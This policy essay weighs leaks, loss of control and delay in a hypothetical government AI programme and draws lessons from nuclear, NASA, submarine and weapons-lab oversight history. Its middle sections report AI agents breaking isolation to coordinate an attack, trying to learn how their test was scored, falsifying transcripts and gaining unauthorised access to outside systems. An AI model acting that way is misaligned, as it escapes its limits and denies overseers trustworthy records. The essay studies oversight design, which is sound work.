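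Better evidence about China would help too. Harris and Harris point to a $275 billion Chinese investment in AI infrastructure and to reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. Both are consistent with a race to superintelligence, but also with a country that wants a strong AI industry and fears losing its experts. It would be much stronger evidence of a race if the Chinese government took scarce chips from commercial users and gave them to a single training project.

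It would also help to know how much a program loses by slowing down for control work, which depends partly on how much a month of lead matters. But the claim that efforts to slow down always fail is mainly a prediction about how governments behave, and so far only companies have been in that position. OpenAI's eleven-day pause shows that a developer can stop briefly under competitive pressure. A government that stopped its program for six months, with China close behind and no agreement in place, would be much stronger evidence against the prediction.

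## Can leaks, loss of control and delay be weighed against each other?

A government willing to slow down would still have to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Harris and Harris want a program to consider how promising its control methods are when it chooses what to develop and when, but they write that this "needs to be balanced with an imperative for speed". They don't suggest a scale for comparing the two.

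A balancing body could use one of three decision rules:

- Expected value. The body converts every risk and delay into one unit, multiplies each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total.
- Fixed limits. The body sets a maximum for each risk in advance, and no gain in speed can justify going over it.
- Separate vetoes. The officials responsible for security, control and speed each judge a proposal from their own side, and any of them can block it.

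The rules can give different answers to the same proposal. The example below uses invented numbers to show why.

### Weighing security against delay

Suppose the program has a 12-month lead and a 40 percent chance of a theft that would erase it. A security package would cut the chance of theft to 10 percent, but installing it would delay the program by three months and reduce the lead to nine. The expected lead is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 months without the package and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 months with it, so the package is worth the delay. If the delay were four months, the expected lead would be 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 months, the same as without the package.

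This comparison is fairly easy because theft and delay can both be measured in months of lead lost, so nobody has to judge how bad either one is. But small changes in the estimates can reverse the result. If the chance of theft without the package is 30 percent, the expected lead without it is 8.4 months, and the package no longer improves on that.

The case for the security package also depends on the length of the lead. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months. In the example, starting with an eight-month lead would leave an expected lead of 4.8 months without the package and 4.5 with it. A program that is only slightly ahead has less reason to spend three months on security, because the delay takes up a larger share of its lead.

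Harris and Harris would reject these numbers. Their claim that America has no lead until it secures its labs amounts to setting the chance of theft at 100 percent, in which case any package that leaves some lead is worth having. But a thief who copies the weights doesn't get the program's chips, so a theft might not erase the whole lead. If it erased only half, the expected lead would be 9.6 months without the package and 8.55 months with it.

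The average lead also doesn't show whether the control researchers would have enough time to finish their work. If they need ten months, they have a 60 percent chance of getting them without the package and no chance with it, because the lead is then only nine months. If they need six months, the package raises their chance from 60 to 90 percent. The body would have to know how long the control work takes before it could say which option is better.

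### Weighing a pause against a rival's victory

Loss of control is harder to convert into months. Suppose a four-month pause would cut the chance of losing control from 8 to 5 percent. Suppose also that each month of delay adds *r* percentage points to the chance that a rival wins, and that a rival's victory is *h* times as bad as loss of control. The pause then lowers the risk of losing control by 3 points and raises the risk of a rival winning by 4*r* points. Weighting the second risk by *h*, the pause is worthwhile only when 4*rh* is less than 3.

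Suppose everyone agrees that *r* is 2. A leader who thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as loss of control sets *h* at 0.5. Then 4*rh* is 4, and the pause isn't worthwhile. A leader who thinks it would be a quarter as bad sets *h* at 0.25. Then 4*rh* is 2, and the pause is worthwhile. The leaders accept the same test results and the same intelligence about the rival. More testing wouldn't change either leader's mind, because they disagree about how bad it would be to live in a world the rival dominates.

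Part of *h* is factual, though, because the rival might lose control of its own system. If the chance of that is 20 percent, *h* is at least 0.2 even for someone who wouldn't otherwise mind the rival's victory. Someone who thinks a rival victory without loss of control is a tenth as bad as loss of control would set *h* at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the pause would be worthwhile. If they thought it was three tenths as bad, *h* would be 0.44, which is too high to justify the pause.

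This gives the program a selfish reason to share some of its control research. If the rival's system becomes safer, *h* falls, and the program can justify longer pauses.

To use expected value, the body needs a probability for each outcome, the effect of delay on the race, and a judgment about how bad each outcome would be. An official who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting whichever number is least certain. Analysts can reasonably estimate *r*, but choosing *h* is a political decision that belongs to elected leaders, and analysts may make it without noticing.

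Expected value can also mislead a program that applies it one decision at a time. Suppose the program accepts a 5 percent chance of losing control on each of ten runs, each time because it judges the next run worth the risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing control at least once is about 40 percent. Each decision might look sensible, but few people would have agreed to all ten at the start.

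### Limits that no gain can buy off

Fixed limits prevent this kind of drift, at least if they apply to the total risk. With them, the body doesn't need to know *h* on the day of the decision, only whether each risk is above its limit. If the limits in the example were a 15 percent chance of theft and a 6 percent chance of losing control, the program would have to buy the package and take the pause, whatever the rival was doing. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints work roughly this way.

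Whoever sets the limits still has to consider the harm from delay, but can do so before there is a particular run to defend. This is an advantage because a leader who has just spent a billion dollars preparing a run is a poor judge of how much risk is acceptable.

Limits can conflict, however. Suppose the program also requires a lead of at least six months. The package and the pause together would leave 12 − 3 − 4 = 5 months, so every option breaks at least one limit. Someone then has to choose which limit to break, which again means weighing one risk against another, probably in a hurry.

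Limits are also crude near the threshold. A 6 percent limit, for example, would require the program to spend a year reducing a risk from 6.1 to 5.9 percent, but not to spend a week reducing one from 5.9 to 2 percent.

Low limits on failure rates are very hard to check by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The result holds only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use.

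IFP has suggested thresholds for slowing the use of AI to automate AI research. One example is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Another is a series of incidents in which misbehaving models cause a set amount of harm. If a threshold were crossed, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power toward safety research or wider use of existing models. This is more flexible than a ban, and companies might accept it more readily. But a threshold based on harm wouldn't help if the first serious incident were so severe that it left no chance to respond.

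Even people with a lot of information can't always tell whether a developer has crossed a limit. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this problem in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But even with access to extensive private data, METR couldn't be sure whether those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had.

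Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. The change may have been an improvement, since a threshold that made sense for earlier models can become useless for later ones. But if a developer can rewrite its own limit, the limit describes what the developer plans to do more than it restricts it. A government program would have the same problem unless someone outside it had to approve the changes.

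### Giving each risk its own veto

Vetoes seem to avoid the need for a common scale. The head of security judges the risk of theft, the head of control judges the risk from the model, and neither has to convert one risk into the other.

The outcome then depends heavily on the default. A training run can't start until everyone signs, so if the head of control refuses, the program pauses automatically. The head of strategy can't veto the pause, because a pause needs no approval. But the new vetting and construction in the security package do need approval, so the head of strategy could block them and leave the program with its existing defenses. A program with three vetoes might therefore run slowly and still be easy to steal from.

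Mistakes also add up. If three officials each refuse one sound proposal in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block 27 percent of sound proposals. The officials have a reason to refuse too often. The head of control will be blamed if a model escapes, but probably not if the program falls a month behind.

People who can block one another tend to bargain. The head of control might agree to sign off on a run if the head of strategy agrees to pay for a new building. This isn't improper, and it may be the only way to get anything done. But the deal weighs one risk against another, as expected value does, and nobody writes the weighting down or has to defend it.

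Vetoes make the most sense when a delay would do little harm and a mistake would be permanent. For example, a head of control should probably be able to stop a team from giving a model access to its own weights, since the team can ask again next week.

### What it would take to stop a state

None of these rules works well unless someone can estimate the risks. For leaks, the usual starting point is a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, defined by the attackers a system should usually be able to stop:

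| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading cyber powers, in their routine operations |
| 5 | Leading cyber powers, in their top-priority operations |

Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says the report recommends the top two levels for models with dangerous capabilities.

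The levels are useful for planning defenses, but the 40 and 10 percent in the example can't be derived from them, because the chance of theft depends on both the program's defenses and how much the rival wants the weights. A site at level 3 might be fairly safe if China has other priorities, but almost certain to lose its weights if China makes stealing them a priority.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of what the top security level would require. The draft comes from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from the leading labs. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend it.

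The draft would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas each within a single building. The connection out of an enclave would be physically too slow to copy a model through. At ten kilobytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take more than three years to leave. The slow connection should protect the weights even if the other defenses fail, which makes it one of the more attractive ideas in the draft.

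It could also cause long delays. Training one model across several sites requires exchanging large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible. They also aren't sure that private companies can vet staff well enough without the government, or that anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with.

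The task force wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In the example, six months without any progress would be too long, because the package breaks even at a delay of four months. But research could presumably continue during much of the switch.

Protecting a finished model is much easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a government or company could build a level 5 site now with proven technology, as long as the site only ran trained models. The site would have fixed software, limited connections and limited physical access. An intelligence agency that uses the same model every day could tolerate those restrictions, but researchers who change their code every hour could not.

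IFP wants the military, intelligence agencies and other government bodies to build a prototype at security level 4 or 5, where companies could move a very sensitive model if they had to. It cites RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. Even the larger version would cost about a thousandth of what the biggest cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025, so the price is not a good reason to wait.

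A site that could also train new models would be far more expensive. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes starting with small pilots that run models but don't train them from scratch. In the meantime, the program would probably have to accept weaker security for training. This is a serious gap because a spy could steal an unfinished model or the methods used to build it.

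Nevo mainly argues that the government should develop the tools for level 5 before deciding whether to use them. This would take money and engineers' time, but it wouldn't slow AI research until someone used the tools. The worked example supports his argument. If early preparation cut the delay caused by the package from three months to one, the expected lead with the package would be 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 months. The package would then increase the expected lead whenever the original chance of theft was above 17.5 percent, instead of 32.5 percent. The body could make the right decision with a much rougher estimate of the danger.

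The techniques and know-how that improve AI systems need securing as well as the weights, and they are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five separate security levels for them. A program would need one estimate for theft of weights and another for theft of ideas, and a slow connection does almost nothing to prevent theft of ideas.

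Security also conflicts with inspection. IFP notes that some methods of letting outsiders verify what a data center is doing would give attackers and insiders more ways in, so it proposes separate sites for verification and for top-level security. A program that did all its work in the most secure building it could design might find it harder to prove to China that it had stopped.

### What a month of delay costs

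Delay seems the easiest of the three to measure because it can be counted in months, and a data center owner can put a price on those months. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. If that cost were spread evenly over the year, the three-month delay in the example would cost more than $125 million.

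But this is the cost to an investor, whereas the balancing body needs to know how much closer a rival gets, which depends on how fast both sides are moving. IFP bases its eight-month estimate on how far Chinese and openly available models have trailed in the past. It thinks tighter chip controls and other measures could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. A four-month pause would use up half of an eight-month lead but only a sixth of a two-year one.

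The rate of progress may also change. If AI starts to do most of the research and doubles the pace, a month's pause will lose as much progress as two months used to bring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even so, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A government program could show unredacted evidence to at least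 its own leaders, but that evidence would still be ambiguous, and the program would know even less about the speed of research in China.

### Estimating the chance of losing control

Loss of control is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer. It breaks down the danger from misaligned models, whose aims conflict with their developers' intentions, into a series of claims. These include that the models are "unlikely" to be concealing strong abilities, that severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists anyway.

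This is a sensible way to organize the argument because critics can see which claim is weak, but it doesn't produce the probability needed to calculate expected value. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company's overall rating for this danger had risen from "very low" to "low". Suppose "low" means 0.8 percent instead of the 8 percent in the example, and a pause would reduce the risk to 0.5 percent. With *r* at 2, the pause would be worthwhile only if *h* were below about 0.04. Two officials could therefore agree that the risk was low and still disagree about the pause.

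Anthropic also lists ways its argument could be wrong. The models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often, than the company believes. Relevant abilities could also change suddenly as models get larger, so an estimate for one model may be a poor guide to the next.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't have the greater access that Anthropic described in a later announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

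Reviewers who see only a developer's account can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't repeat the tests behind it. A body that weighs leaks, loss of control and delay against each other would need access to the test records and the models.

Evidence from real incidents is more concrete, but it can be incomplete or false. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how their test was scored. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

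Tests of one agent at a time may underestimate the risk. An agent that lacks the skill or persistence to cause much damage alone may succeed with the help of hundreds of others. The agents' failures also wouldn't be independent, so the program couldn't treat 1,200 agents as 1,200 separate small risks.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked. At that rate, 14 of the 200 control trials in the earlier example would have partly false transcripts, more than the 6 suspicious results the staff were arguing over. The rate would probably be much lower in ordinary tests, since these agents were trying to cheat. But a control team can't assume its records are accurate when the system it is testing has a reason to change them.

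Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. A balancing body that had to decide within a week whether to resume work would face similar limits.

Anthropic had trouble counting its own incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic might not have run it if an outside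 group hadn't asked for the records.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. If she is right, a limit of 6 percent would be falsely precise, and so would a calculation that depended on the difference between 8 and 5 percent.

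### Deciding with rough estimates

A body with poor estimates can still work out how wrong those estimates would have to be to change its decision. In the example, suppose the intelligence agencies can't give an exact figure for *r* but are confident that it is below 0.5, because the rival is far behind. Then 4*rh* is less than 2*h*, and the pause is worthwhile even for someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as loss of control. If *r* is 5, the pause is worthwhile only when *h* is below 0.15. Leaders would need to agree about *h* only in the cases between these extremes.

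This approach works better for security than for control. Theft and delay both affect the lead, and the government can reduce the harm from a mistake by preparing stronger defenses early. It can't yet do much to make a doubtful estimate of loss-of-control risk reliable. A fixed limit on the total loss-of-control risk across all runs is probably safer than a new calculation for each run, provided the program treats an inconclusive test as a failure to meet the limit. That would mean some long and possibly unnecessary pauses.

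If leaders decide to go ahead anyway, they should record the value of *h* they used and who chose it. A reviewer could then tell whether they had misread the evidence or had feared the rival more than the AI.

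## Should the officials responsible for speed also be responsible for safety and security?

The same official may be responsible for judging how much of a threat a rival poses and for beating that rival. Harris and Harris would accept this and add an ombudsman to warn the leadership, while Hastings-Woodhouse would give a separate board the final veto. American nuclear, space and naval programs have tried versions of both approaches. The findings of official inquiries into the results support a compromise in which one leader is responsible for the whole program but a separate staff can refuse to approve the work.

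### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and decide whether the plants were safe enough to license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing, describes the results in its official history.

In 1956, the AEC was reviewing an application to build an advanced reactor near Detroit and Toledo. Its expert advisers wrote that they didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. But the AEC badly wanted the plant. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency hadn't yet decided on the permit. The commissioners approved it by three votes to one, on the condition that the company resolve the safety questions before running the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted yes,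 admitted they wouldn't ordinarily grant such a permit, but said waiting "might delay a very important program".

Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the coolant. The builders had added the plate late in construction as a safety measure, so the accident doesn't clearly show that either side was right.

After the 1956 dispute, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC considered splitting it. The committee's staff advised against this, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people to a purely regulatory agency. Congress instead required public hearings on reactor applications and made the advisers' reports on them public. A secret AI program couldn't copy either remedy, and it would have the same trouble recruiting for a separate regulator.

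These reforms didn't protect the money for safety research. In the 1960s, companies began ordering much larger reactors, and the advisers worried that molten fuel might break through the containment building if the emergency cooling failed. The AEC had planned a test reactor to study such accidents, but it diverted money from that project to breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, even though its advisers and regulatory staff objected. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small preliminary tests. About 90 percent of the emergency coolant flowed out through the break that had caused the simulated accident, without reaching the core.

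The simulated core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests didn't show that real cooling systems would fail. But utilities and Congress were pressing the AEC to license plants faster, and the agency tried to keep the results quiet, even from the committee that oversaw it. It then rushed out interim safety rules, which led to 135 days of hearings. After the hearings, the AEC made small but important changes. Its engineers may have been roughly right, but by then many people no longer believed them.

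Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. Critics wanted a regulator that didn't also promote the nuclear industry, while President Nixon wanted a new agency that could speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), opened in January 1975, alongside a research and development agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

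Four years later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it hadn't made overall safety its main concern. If a problem affected several plants, staff could label it "generic" and license an individual plant without solving it. Malfunctions like those at Three Mile Island had already happened elsewhere, but nobody had put the reports together. The commission also saw signs that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulators, who kept much the same job and habits after Congress changed whom they answered to.

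The NRC then suspended new operating licenses, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site and set up an office to study operating data.

Devanney's *conflict of interest yes please* defends the AEC's double role, arguing that the plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. That record is some evidence for the double role, but a reactor can come close to disaster without hurting anyone outside. In the Three Mile Island accident, fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. A better argument for the double role is that a regulator responsible only for safety has little reason to care about delay.

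### NASA's two shuttle accidents

NASA had its own safety staff, but it lost two space shuttles after managers discounted engineers' concerns. The night before Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the cold might stop the rubber seals from working. Company managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the warning. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission blamed a flawed decision process and pressure from an accelerating flight schedule. It also noted that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the critical discussions. NASA then created a safety office that reported directly to its administrator.

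That direct line wasn't enough. By 2003, when Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, the safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money and couldn't do detailed analysis of their own. Managers were trying to finish part of the space station by February 2004, and NASA had given them a screen saver that counted down to the deadline. After foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing during launch, engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them.

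The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 13 members and about 120 investigators worked for nearly seven months, according to its *Report Synopsis*. The board found a "broken safety culture", the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported, and noted that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

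The board proposed an independent technical authority for the shuttle. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would maintain the technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide "what is and is not an anomalous event". NASA headquarters would fund it directly so that shuttle managers couldn't cut its budget.

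Giving someone other than the shuttle managers the power to define an anomaly might have saved Columbia. In October 2002, foam struck a booster rocket on another shuttle. Managers chose not to classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly. That classification would have forced them to deal with it before the next launch. Columbia took off about three months later. In an AI program, whoever held this power would decide whether the 6 suspicious trials out of 200 in the earlier example were a warning about the model or just bad summaries.

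NASA set up a technical authority, later reorganized it, and resumed shuttle flights in July 2005. The following year, its chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed a launch because foam still worried them. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, but if it hadn't, it would have been clear who had objected and who had accepted the risk.

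The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but that isn't much evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of completing 22 more flights safely would still have been about two in three.

Ignoring the warnings didn't save time, either. According to Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, each accident delayed shuttle flights by just over two years.

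### Submarines and naval reactors

The Navy provides the strongest case for making the same official responsible for speed and safety. One admiral heads Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion, and answers for the reactors' design, performance and safety. The office has no separate safety department, so its engineers can't leave safety to someone else. After the Columbia accident, Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, told Congress that a culture of safety had allowed Naval Reactors to succeed for 55 years. Bowman was then its director and not a neutral witness, but few people dispute that its record is excellent.

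The Navy divides authority more formally to prevent submarines from flooding. In April 1963, the submarine Thresher sank during deep-diving tests, killing all 129 people aboard, according to the Congressional Record (2003). Before the submarine left the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of its pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent below standard. The yard didn't test most of the others. The Navy responded to the sinking with SUBSAFE, a program that covers the parts that keep a submarine from flooding or return it to the surface if it does.

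In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), the officer responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements explained the program to Congress. A program manager controls a submarine's budget and schedule, but other engineers set the requirements, and separate safety staff check that the submarine meets them. The manager can choose only among solutions that the engineers have approved. The safety staff need a record of a measurement or test for each critical weld or valve. Without it, they can refuse to certify the submarine, even if the work is good.

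The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963, or about one every three years. Since then, it has lost only one at sea, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion didn't have SUBSAFE certification, and Naval Sea Systems Command says that the Navy has never lost a submarine that did.

This comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it is. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, warns that the count depends on whether it includes shipyard accidents and submarines that the Navy raised and returned to service. The early figures also include primitive submarines and wartime accidents. From 1946 to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines at sea, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, instead of one. The fleet has shrunk and its technology has improved, but SUBSAFE probably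 accounts for much of the difference.

A safety certificate covers only the dangers its designers had in mind. In 2012, a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine Miami, and the Navy scrapped it rather than pay for the repairs. This wasn't really a failure of SUBSAFE, which wasn't designed to prevent arson. In an AI program, tests for deception might likewise miss a planted backdoor.

Other things help explain the Navy's success. Its reactor designs change slowly, and it operates many similar submarines, so engineers can learn from a fault on one before it causes an accident on another. It selects and trains its officers carefully. The director of Naval Reactors is also partly independent of the Navy, because the director answers to the Energy Department as well. Other admirals command the submarines, so an officer who needs a submarine at sea next week can't simply approve its reactor.

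After the Thresher sank, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE and limited how deep its other submarines could dive until they met the new requirements. It did this during the Cold War, while competing with the Soviet fleet, which is some evidence that it's possible to slow down during a race. However, the Navy acted only after 129 people had died, and it later postponed some of the Scorpion's SUBSAFE work to shorten an overhaul. The Scorpion then sank too. Nobody has established why, and the postponed work might not have saved it.

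### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, which the government owns and contractors run, had a similar problem with security. In 1999, after allegations that China had stolen warhead designs, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. A board panel led by former senator Warren Rudman concluded that the department had embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst" for two decades (PFIAB). The panel also called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" that couldn't reform itself, the Arms Control Association reported.

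Government Executive's *The Science of Secrets* (1999) reported that both the scientists and the officials supervising them had failed. The laboratories had security lapses, and headquarters ignored more than a decade of warnings. Laboratory staff resented federal control, while federal officials resented how independent the laboratories were.

Rudman's panel wanted a semi-autonomous agency to run the weapons work inside the Energy Department. Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, preferred a new undersecretary and told senators not to "build a Berlin Wall between our science and defense programs", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Rudman wanted Congress to write the change into law because a later secretary could undo an internal reform. Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee noted a precedent, in which one administration set up an independent office to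 assess security and the next undid it. But the committee's leaders had doubts about a semi-autonomous agency.

Congress created the agency anyway, as the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began work in March 2000. The reform separated the weapons program from the rest of the department but put one administrator in charge of both the weapons work and its security.

The agency's independence was in doubt almost immediately. Richardson temporarily made the department's chief information officer responsible for the agency's computer systems as well. In April, a congressional panel concluded that the agency was too weak and too dependent on the department to protect the country's nuclear secrets, according to Route Fifty's *Hill blasts DOE security* (2000).

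Later reviews were also critical. In 2006, a contract employee illegally took classified information from the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, described this as the latest in a series of prominent security incidents there over almost a decade. In 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at a weapons plant in Tennessee and reached a building full of bomb-grade uranium. Two years later, a congressional advisory panel led by Norman Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies concluded that the reform had failed and recommended giving the energy secretary clear responsibility for the weapons program again.

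These failures are evidence against an agency that is only partly separate, where officials at two levels do overlapping work and argue over who is in charge. They are much weaker evidence against a security office with its own staff and the authority to stop work, because Congress didn't create one.

### The missing disks at Los Alamos

Los Alamos has also stopped work partly because of a security threat that didn't exist. On July 7, 2004, staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later, a laser partly blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. On July 16, the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, halted everything except critical work.

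By mid-August, news reports citing an FBI investigation said that the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The Energy Department later confirmed this. CBS News reported that staff had recorded bar codes for two disks that nobody ever made. According to AP's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, the laboratory might have solved the mystery that summer if two employees hadn't falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks existed.

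The stoppage continued after the discovery that nothing was missing. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), managers sorted 384 activities by risk, and the 341 least risky had all resumed by August 18, 2004. Most of the riskiest restarted between October and February. The last activity returned to normal on May 27, 2005, more than ten months after the halt.

Nobody knows what the stoppage cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million and the NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million, but GAO found neither figure accurate. The laboratory had used a formula instead of recording how staff spent their time, and had left out most support costs. The NNSA counted an entire unit as stopped until its last activity restarted, even if most of its staff were back at work. When the NNSA asked the laboratory to reconstruct some of the records, the laboratory said this would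 take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million.

The delays to research were uneven. One important nuclear test slipped by at least six months, and in late 2005 the laboratory expected to finish repairing a facility that takes X-ray images of mock weapons about six months late. But almost all the programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, according to their managers. This was partly because the laboratory let some urgent work continue under special supervision, such as shipping nuclear fuel to France for a test. Delaying that shipment would have set the project back several years and added $1 billion to its cost.

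Nanos stopped the laboratory partly because of a theft that never happened, but the stoppage wasn't a complete mistake. Reviewers found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, including 430 that staff had to fix before restarting. The laboratory also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and other storage devices it no longer needed, and moved the remaining 20,000 into guarded vaults. A smaller halt might have achieved much of this. The NNSA's local manager had earlier discussed shutting individual facilities in turn, but he and the laboratory hadn't agreed on a plan.

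Nanos was responsible for both the laboratory's research and its safety, and he still stopped nearly all the research. So an official with both responsibilities doesn't always favor speed. Restarting was harder than stopping, though, because the riskier activities needed approval from both Nanos and the local federal manager, and work with classified disks also needed approval from the deputy energy secretary.

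If an AI program had the eight-month lead that IFP estimated, a stoppage this long could erase all of it. A staged restart would reduce the damage. At Los Alamos, 89 percent of the activities were running again within five weeks, although the rest included much of the most important work.

### What made a refusal count

Independent funding mattered in several of these cases. The AEC could divert money from safety research because the same commissioners controlled both budgets, and NASA's safety staff had to rely on the program they were checking. Separation doesn't completely solve this problem. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, describes the NRC's "near-death experience" in the 1990s, when the senators who controlled its budget threatened deep cuts to its staff.

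In an AI program, the control team's budget would have to include computing power. If the head of strategy could take chips away from the team during a crisis, it might have to stop testing when the results mattered most. The chips would be harder to take away if the team had a guaranteed share that only the head of the program could reduce, and only in writing. The control team would also need engineers whose promotions didn't depend on the managers building the model.

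Safety staff also need the right to refuse approval. In 1956 the AEC's advisers could only warn the commissioners, whereas the Navy's certifiers can withhold a submarine's certificate. A missing test or a part that doesn't meet the standard is sufficient grounds, so the certifiers don't have to weigh the safety risk against the threat from the Soviet fleet.

This narrow kind of refusal could work well in an AI program. A certifier could block a training run because the control team hadn't finished its tests, or because no one could explain the gaps in the records. The certifier wouldn't need a classified estimate of Chinese progress, and the head of the program couldn't dismiss the refusal as bad strategy. If the tests were complete but the results were unclear, the program's leaders would still have to weigh the danger of going ahead against the disadvantages of waiting.

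Pressure from above can weaken even a legal right to refuse. In 2025, a member of the Trump administration's cost-cutting office told NRC staff to "rubber stamp" nuclear projects from the Energy and Defense departments, according to *Rubber Stamp?* (2025), an RTO Insider opinion article critical of the administration. A certifier inside a secret program would have fewer outsiders to complain to about such pressure.

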